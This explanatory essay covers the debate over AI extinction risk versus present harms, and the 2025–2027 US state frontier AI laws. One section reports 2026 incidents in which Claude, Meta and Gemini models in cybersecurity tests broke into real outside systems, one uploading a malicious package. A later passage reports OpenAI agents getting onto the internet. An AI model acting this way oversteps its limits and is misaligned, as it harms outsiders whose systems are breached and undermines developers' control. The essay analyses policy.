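In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* replied in June with an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an answer to the editorial, points out that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it.

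Whether talk of extinction is a distraction depends partly on whether the danger is real. Time spent trying to prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile if there is a serious chance of one, even if other problems get less attention, but it is wasted if there is no such chance, even if no other problem suffers. Both sides can still ask whether attention to extinction has reduced attention to present harms, and a few researchers have tried to find out.

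*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences between newspapers' styles would not affect the results. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

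The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, they also strengthened the belief that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points. This effect shrank to 0.12 points in the third experiment and was no longer statistically significant after correction.

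One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because that many tests will produce some striking results by chance, they corrected for the number. After the correction, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (0.051, where the limit is 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. The article's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes says more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

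The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas most critics worry about years of coverage and its effect on institutions. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a foundation that gives more money to one cause has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

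### Laws and money

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes away from work on present harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.

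Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The best counterexample is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which concentrated on existential risk. They reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss.

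Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics and funding for its organisations held steady or grew. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT made almost everything to do with AI more popular, and ethics organisations might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. They use the same reasoning when they attribute the rise in AI investment to ChatGPT. They concede that some distraction is possible, since removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe and funders have to choose between the two kinds of work.

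Karen Hao makes a more specific accusation in *Empire of AI*. According to a summary in the newsletter of Open Humanities Press, a publisher of critical theory, she argues that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic kept government discussions centred on "frontier" models with dangerous capabilities, which helped shift attention away from regulating the models they were already selling. Surveys can't test this claim; that would take evidence of what the companies asked officials for and what those officials would otherwise have done.

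The public, at least, has shown little interest in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter. They also tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This forces trade-offs that rating scales let people avoid. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

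Trippenbach and colleagues worry about human extinction, and want campaigners to win public support for AI regulation by talking about jobs and children. An AI ethics researcher might welcome the advice but resent the reason for it, because it treats present harms partly as a way of recruiting people to another cause. Extinction may still persuade some people despite coming last of the six themes tested, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about it.

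### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for critics' habit of accepting an industry's inflated claims. If a company boasts that its advertising software can control what people buy, and a critic warns that such software threatens democracy, both are telling the company's customers that the software works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, applies the idea to warnings about AI.

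Vinsel did not use the word only for people who fear extinction. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he complains that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology in public but choose to study the latest hyped inventions before these have hurt anyone. Dawn Nafus made a similar complaint about the conference where a quarter of the programme was about AI.

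Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the charge that safety warnings exaggerate most forcefully, in Scientific American in 2023. They called many AI publications junk science, and gave as an example a 155-page paper in which Microsoft's researchers claimed to find sparks of general intelligence in GPT-4. The pause letter cites the same paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Hanna and Bender had good reason to distrust Microsoft's tests of a model whose details were secret and whose maker Microsoft had invested in. But the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that the letter's forecast was closer to the truth than their scepticism, and a warning isn't hype if the product later does what the warning said.

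The advertising argument also depends on the warnings bringing in money. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They also note that companies with dangerous products, such as cigarettes and oil, have usually played down the dangers. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that thought such warnings were good publicity would have little reason to do this.

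A company could still do both, hiding particular faults while making grand claims about what AI will be able to do. So the argument gives a good reason to discount what executives say about their own products, but much less reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. A warning may also be true even if the person giving it stands to gain from it.

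### TESCREAL

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the deeper problem lies in the ideas of the people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less anything. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, for instance to live far longer. Effective altruists try to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermists count effects on the far future among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and colleagues had already called longtermism a dangerous ideology in their answer to the pause letter.

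According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, her paper with Torres traces the moral outlook behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain common in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. Transhumanism and eugenics are historically linked, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

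Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks any delay will cost lives, do share unusual assumptions. Both believe that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs holds them all, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to be enhanced or to settle space.

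*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, identifies the logical mistake in the historical part of the TESCREAL argument as the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by where it came from. For example, Ronald Fisher, who did more than anyone to popularise the significance tests that Hoes and Gilardi used, was a committed eugenicist, but the tests work equally well for people who despise his politics.

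The history of an idea can still show where to look for a mistake. If someone says that future minds would be better than ours, anyone who knows about eugenics has reason to ask who decides what "better" means. But the fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on that judgement. Brennan points out that most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades, so it threatens people already alive, and the worry doesn't require a theory about trillions of future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone in thirty years.

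That is mostly right, though philosophy matters again when someone proposes sacrificing people alive today for a tiny reduction in a distant risk. Brennan replies that longtermists debate such trades as puzzles and rarely act on them.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument unrelated to ancestry. In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An inspector can load a bridge with the heaviest lorries it is meant to carry, but there is no equivalent test for a program that is supposed to do anything. This is the strongest part of their case, and many safety researchers would accept it. It weakens the hope in the pause letter that six months of rule-writing could make such systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but it supports the letter's demand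 to stop. According to Brennan, Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

### Who writes with whom

The two camps also work separately to some extent. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified a paper as pure safety if it used only terms from their safety list, such as "reward hacking", as pure ethics if it used only ethics terms, and as mixed if it used both. They then classified each researcher in the same way, based on that person's papers, and looked at who had written with whom.

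Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, compared with about half if safety and ethics authors had chosen partners at random. But this figure seems to leave out many people. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety authors work with their own side 73.5% of the time and ethics authors 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, those percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, stay within a camp. The calculation matches the reported figure exactly only if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

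Roytburg and Miller's evidence that the link between the camps is fragile also has limits. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of this dependence on a few authors therefore seems to be a feature of co-authorship in general. A separate measure does show a moderate gap between the camps, with chains of up to five collaborations connecting 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against an expected 21.5%.

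Keywords are a crude guide, since someone who mentions both "fairness" and "robustness" may have no interest in the quarrel. The study would also miss a safety researcher who reads ethics papers closely but never writes one. Still, it suggests that the public argument makes the division look sharper than it is among working researchers.

### The break-ins of 2026

Losing control of an AI system stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public code repository.

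In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but the company found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

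A safety researcher will notice that the models continued when they had reason to stop, while an AI ethics researcher will notice that a company tested hacking software with a working internet connection and put outsiders at risk without their consent. Both descriptions are accurate. The incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as an imaginary future risk, because the break-ins were real and had victims. They don't show that extinction is near, since people had given the models hacking tasks.

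Many critics still distrust the industry's warnings about AI. *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026), a newsletter of 17 September, discussed several of them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a global slowdown, and OpenAI had urged the British government to regulate the most powerful models. The newsletter noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Following the writer Cory Doctorow, it argued that such claims work as promotion and that people should ask who benefits from them.

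It is a fair question to ask of any company about to sell shares, but the timing has another explanation. Models had been breaking into other people's computers that summer. Critics can also say that a company wants to look powerful if it asks for a law and wants to escape control if it opposes one, so their argument can't tell us which motive is at work. It would be more useful to check whether the proposed law binds the company that asked for it and covers the products already on sale.

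### Attempts at common ground

Some scholars refused to take sides from the start. In a July 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that a purely technical programme for AI safety was inadequate. They said only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions that build and use it, could limit both current and potential dangers. The break-ins illustrate this, since better training might have made Claude stop and better procedures would have kept the test off the internet.

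Others connect the two kinds of risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if no system escapes human control. Machine-written fake news might, for example, leave people so distrustful that a government can't organise a response to a severe pandemic. The pause letter cites this paper in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later distinguished "decisive" risk, a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

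If Kasirzadeh is right that harms can build up in this way, work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk, and the two camps have less reason to compete for money. But accumulative risk is hard to measure. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer no probabilities and suggest that others try to estimate them. The idea may also fail to reconcile the two camps. The arrest of a man over a mistranslated "good morning" was wrong in itself, and many AI ethics researchers would object to an argument that made it important only as a step towards collapse.

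Roytburg and Miller propose practical cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics. Interpretability tools from safety research could help auditors find out why a model treats groups of people differently. Methods from AI ethics for involving the people a system affects could help safety researchers decide which human values a model should follow. They also suggest tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats groups fairly. A single pass result would hide which half a model nearly failed, so developers would need to publish the two results separately as well.

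The Future of Life Institute has moved towards the critics' concerns. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, it and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called for three American policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". A declaration of March 2026, which the institute lists among its open letters, warns that companies are replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and colleagues had accused the pause letter of ignoring this concentration of power. The institute's 2025 statement, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Gebru and Torres, who ask why anyone should build AGI at all, would probably object to making the ban conditional.

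## The frontier AI laws of 2025 to 2027 and what the critics wanted instead

Three American states now have laws meant to prevent the kind of catastrophe that worried many people who signed the pause letter. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The laws require the biggest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires an outside audit, but none of them pauses AI development. Critics of the industry wanted much larger changes.

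### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, about two and a half times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover a university that adapts an open model or a hospital that buys a chatbot. New York and Illinois followed California closely.

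A large developer has to publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results would make it add safeguards, and how it protects its weights from theft. California defines a catastrophic risk as a material danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. New York uses the same definition and requires identical frameworks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The definition doesn't cover a hiring program that rejects women, however many it rejects.

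New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If people are in imminent danger, a New York developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

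By that definition, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the Claude break-ins of 2026, because no one has reported any injuries and the company found no attempt at concealment. This is a gap, since many people would expect a safety law to cover an AI system breaking into strangers' computers.

Legislators weakened the laws before finalizing them. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of whistleblower protections for contractors. Data workers are often contractors, so the loss of those protections affects some of the people critics worry about most. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations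 (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version requires no audits and has no whistleblower protections.

Illinois kept both the audits and the penalties. Its audits start in January 2028, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Elsewhere it is hard to know whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

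### Europe regulates uses as well

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for the makers of general-purpose models, the strictest of which start at a tenth of California's computing threshold. Most of the Act, though, concerns what people use AI for. It bans some uses, such as social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment). It classes others as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking, decisions on welfare benefits and much police work. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data, keep records and design the systems so that a person can override them.

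The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on model makers since August 2025. Companies have had to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, as Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) note in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. The high-risk rules were due to start that month too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In March 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The rules on welfare and hiring, the subjects that Virginia Eubanks and other critics wrote about in the 2010s, would therefore be among the last to apply.

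### What AI Now asked for

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in 2017, has the most detailed alternative programme. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. They doubted that AI products worked well and saw no profitable use for them on the horizon, which was already a risky forecast in June 2025. But they also say that their case holds whether or not the technology works, and most of their demands don't depend on whether it does.

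| Demand | The three state laws | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the most harmful uses | No | EU bans social scoring, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| Publish details of training data | No | EU requires a summary; another California law requires documentation |
| Independent oversight and testing | Illinois, from 2028 | EU requires outside checks on some high-risk products |
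| Let affected people override or refuse a system | No | EU will require human oversight of high-risk uses; some union contracts go further |
| Separate cloud companies from model makers | No | No |
| Stop or limit new data centres | No | Some cities, states and countries have paused construction |
| Strengthen workers' power | California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers | Union contracts |

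Brennan and colleagues want short, absolute bans on specific uses of AI. A company could not use surveillance data to set a customer's price or a worker's wage, and an insurer could not use AI to deny a health claim. They prefer bans to audits and risk assessments because bans are easier to administer and because, in their view, procedures have tended to strengthen the leading companies. The argument is good where the use itself is the harm, but it works less well for a general-purpose model, because a ban on "helping with biology" would also block a great deal of useful help.

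Their competition proposals are the most radical. Cloud companies could not sell foundation models, and the big technology companies would have to turn their cloud businesses into independent firms. Chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Amazon now rents out computers, develops its own models and owns part of Anthropic, and under these rules it could not do all three. No law in the table goes nearly as far. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice proposed to stop Google from investing in AI companies, but later revised the proposal. New York asks privately held developers who owns them but does not limit ownership, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

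For data centres, the programme includes quarterly public reports on water and energy, an end to state tax exemptions, and separate electricity rates so that households don't pay for new power lines. It also includes a halt to new construction until such protections exist. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted construction. New York has therefore acted on one of AI Now's main demands and also passed a frontier law, so a government can do both.

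Unions have done more than legislatures to influence whether a system is used at all. Brennan and colleagues want councils of the people a system affects to have a say in that decision. The closest example in their report is at Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group. Nurses there said a program underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. They stopped its rollout and made Kaiser set up a committee to oversee it. In Pennsylvania, a union of state employees negotiated a worker board to oversee the government's use of generative AI. Both cases depended on a strong union, which the labellers in Nairobi do not have.

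### Few companies and a clear duty

The case for the narrow laws starts with the size of the harm. A court can order a company to compensate someone whom a program wrongly refused a job, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, and the company responsible might not survive. It therefore makes sense to set rules for that kind of danger in advance. Only a few developers could cause it, so the state can identify them all and regulate only them. The duties are also easy to check, at least on paper, because a company either published its framework and reported within 72 hours or did not.

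Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for starting with transparency because it produces the evidence lawmakers need for stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that this is too slow by Amodei's own reckoning, since he expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two and legislatures take longer than that to act. I think the reply is right about the timing, but it is an argument for stronger safety laws and would not satisfy AI Now.

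AI Now objects that these laws do not change which companies own the machines. The state laws support this objection. A developer writes its own framework, so the law mostly punishes it for breaking promises it chose to make. The punishment is also small, since $1 million covers about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The only provision on ownership is in SB 53, which calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The cluster could make researchers less dependent on the companies if the state pays for a large enough one.

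But the critics' proposals and the frontier laws deal with different problems. Breaking up Google would not stop a model from helping somebody make a pathogen, and it might leave regulators with more developers to watch. AI Now could answer that companies racing for dominance take more risks, which is plausible but hard to measure. Likewise, a perfect safety framework would not raise a data labeller's pay or lower a household's electricity bill. Criticism of the frontier laws is strongest when it concerns what they were supposed to do, as with the break-ins.

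### Can a law be about "AI"?

Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue that laws intended to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail" because the term is too unclear. It can refer to a method, a single model, an app, an industry or an imaginary superintelligence, and speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that there is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and that the things that do count have no common essence.

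Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar argument about protest. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of moral panic, newspapers and politicians exaggerate a minor threat and blame a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic reverses this pattern, because the people who sell the product are spreading the alarm. They argue that a demonstrator with a poster of a killer robot therefore helps the companies, much as Lucy Suchman and Lee Vinsel had argued that critics do.

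The conclusion about laws doesn't follow. Foods such as honey, frozen fish and chewing gum have no common essence either, but governments still limit the bacteria in milk. A law needs a workable definition of what it regulates, and SB 53 has one, stated in computing operations and dollars. Luccioni and LaCroix concede that laws on particular applications exist, such as a British one aimed at models that generate child sexual abuse material and a Colorado one on discrimination in hiring, and they recommend writing more. Their best example of failure is a Canadian bill that never passed, which left "high impact systems" for later regulations to define. That example supports only the narrower claim that leaving a key term undefined is risky.

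Their criticism of the 10²⁶ threshold is better. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same number, and they say it was out of date almost at once. If developers keep finding cheaper ways to train, as DeepSeek did with V3, a leading model could fall below the threshold, and a law with a clear definition would still not cover it. SB 53 does have a state department recommend updates every year, which resembles the critics' suggestion to copy the expert panels that have kept the 1987 ozone treaty up to date.

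The claim that protests help the companies fits protests about killer robots better than protests against data centres. People who object to a building know exactly what they are objecting to, and a company gains nothing when a city stops it from building. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet and into datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue persuasively that talk of "rogue" agents excused the company by presenting its security failure as a quirk of the software. Ordinary law on negligence and consumer protection could handle a lot of this. A German court has already held chatbot operators liable for false answers, though such rulings are still rare.

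### Hospitals, trials and resilience

All the laws so far regulate developers or particular uses of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the rest of society needs at least as much attention. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave feedback on AI Now's report, but his position differs from the report's.

Kapoor and two colleagues sort responses to AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who take only the obstacles seriously try to protect existing professions and rules from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both seriously. For example, if AI finds promising drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years.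 Sceptics tend to stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe.

They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they call resilience the most neglected defence. The state laws can slow down a handful of developers, but an open-weight model with similar abilities tends to appear within months, perhaps from a company in China that no American attorney general can easily fine. By then it matters whether hospitals have patched their software and whether laboratories that sell DNA check their orders. The weakness is that no one is clearly responsible for resilience. SB 53 names the companies that must act and the official who can punish them, but nobody has yet specified who in society must build resilience or who would enforce it.

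AI Now would probably disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about the Kaiser nurses. AI Now sees workers using their power to keep out a bad system. Kapoor and colleagues, who warn that limits on technology can become a goal in themselves, would want to know whether the nurses were protecting patients or an existing way of working. In this case someone could find out by comparing the program's ratings with what later happened to the patients.
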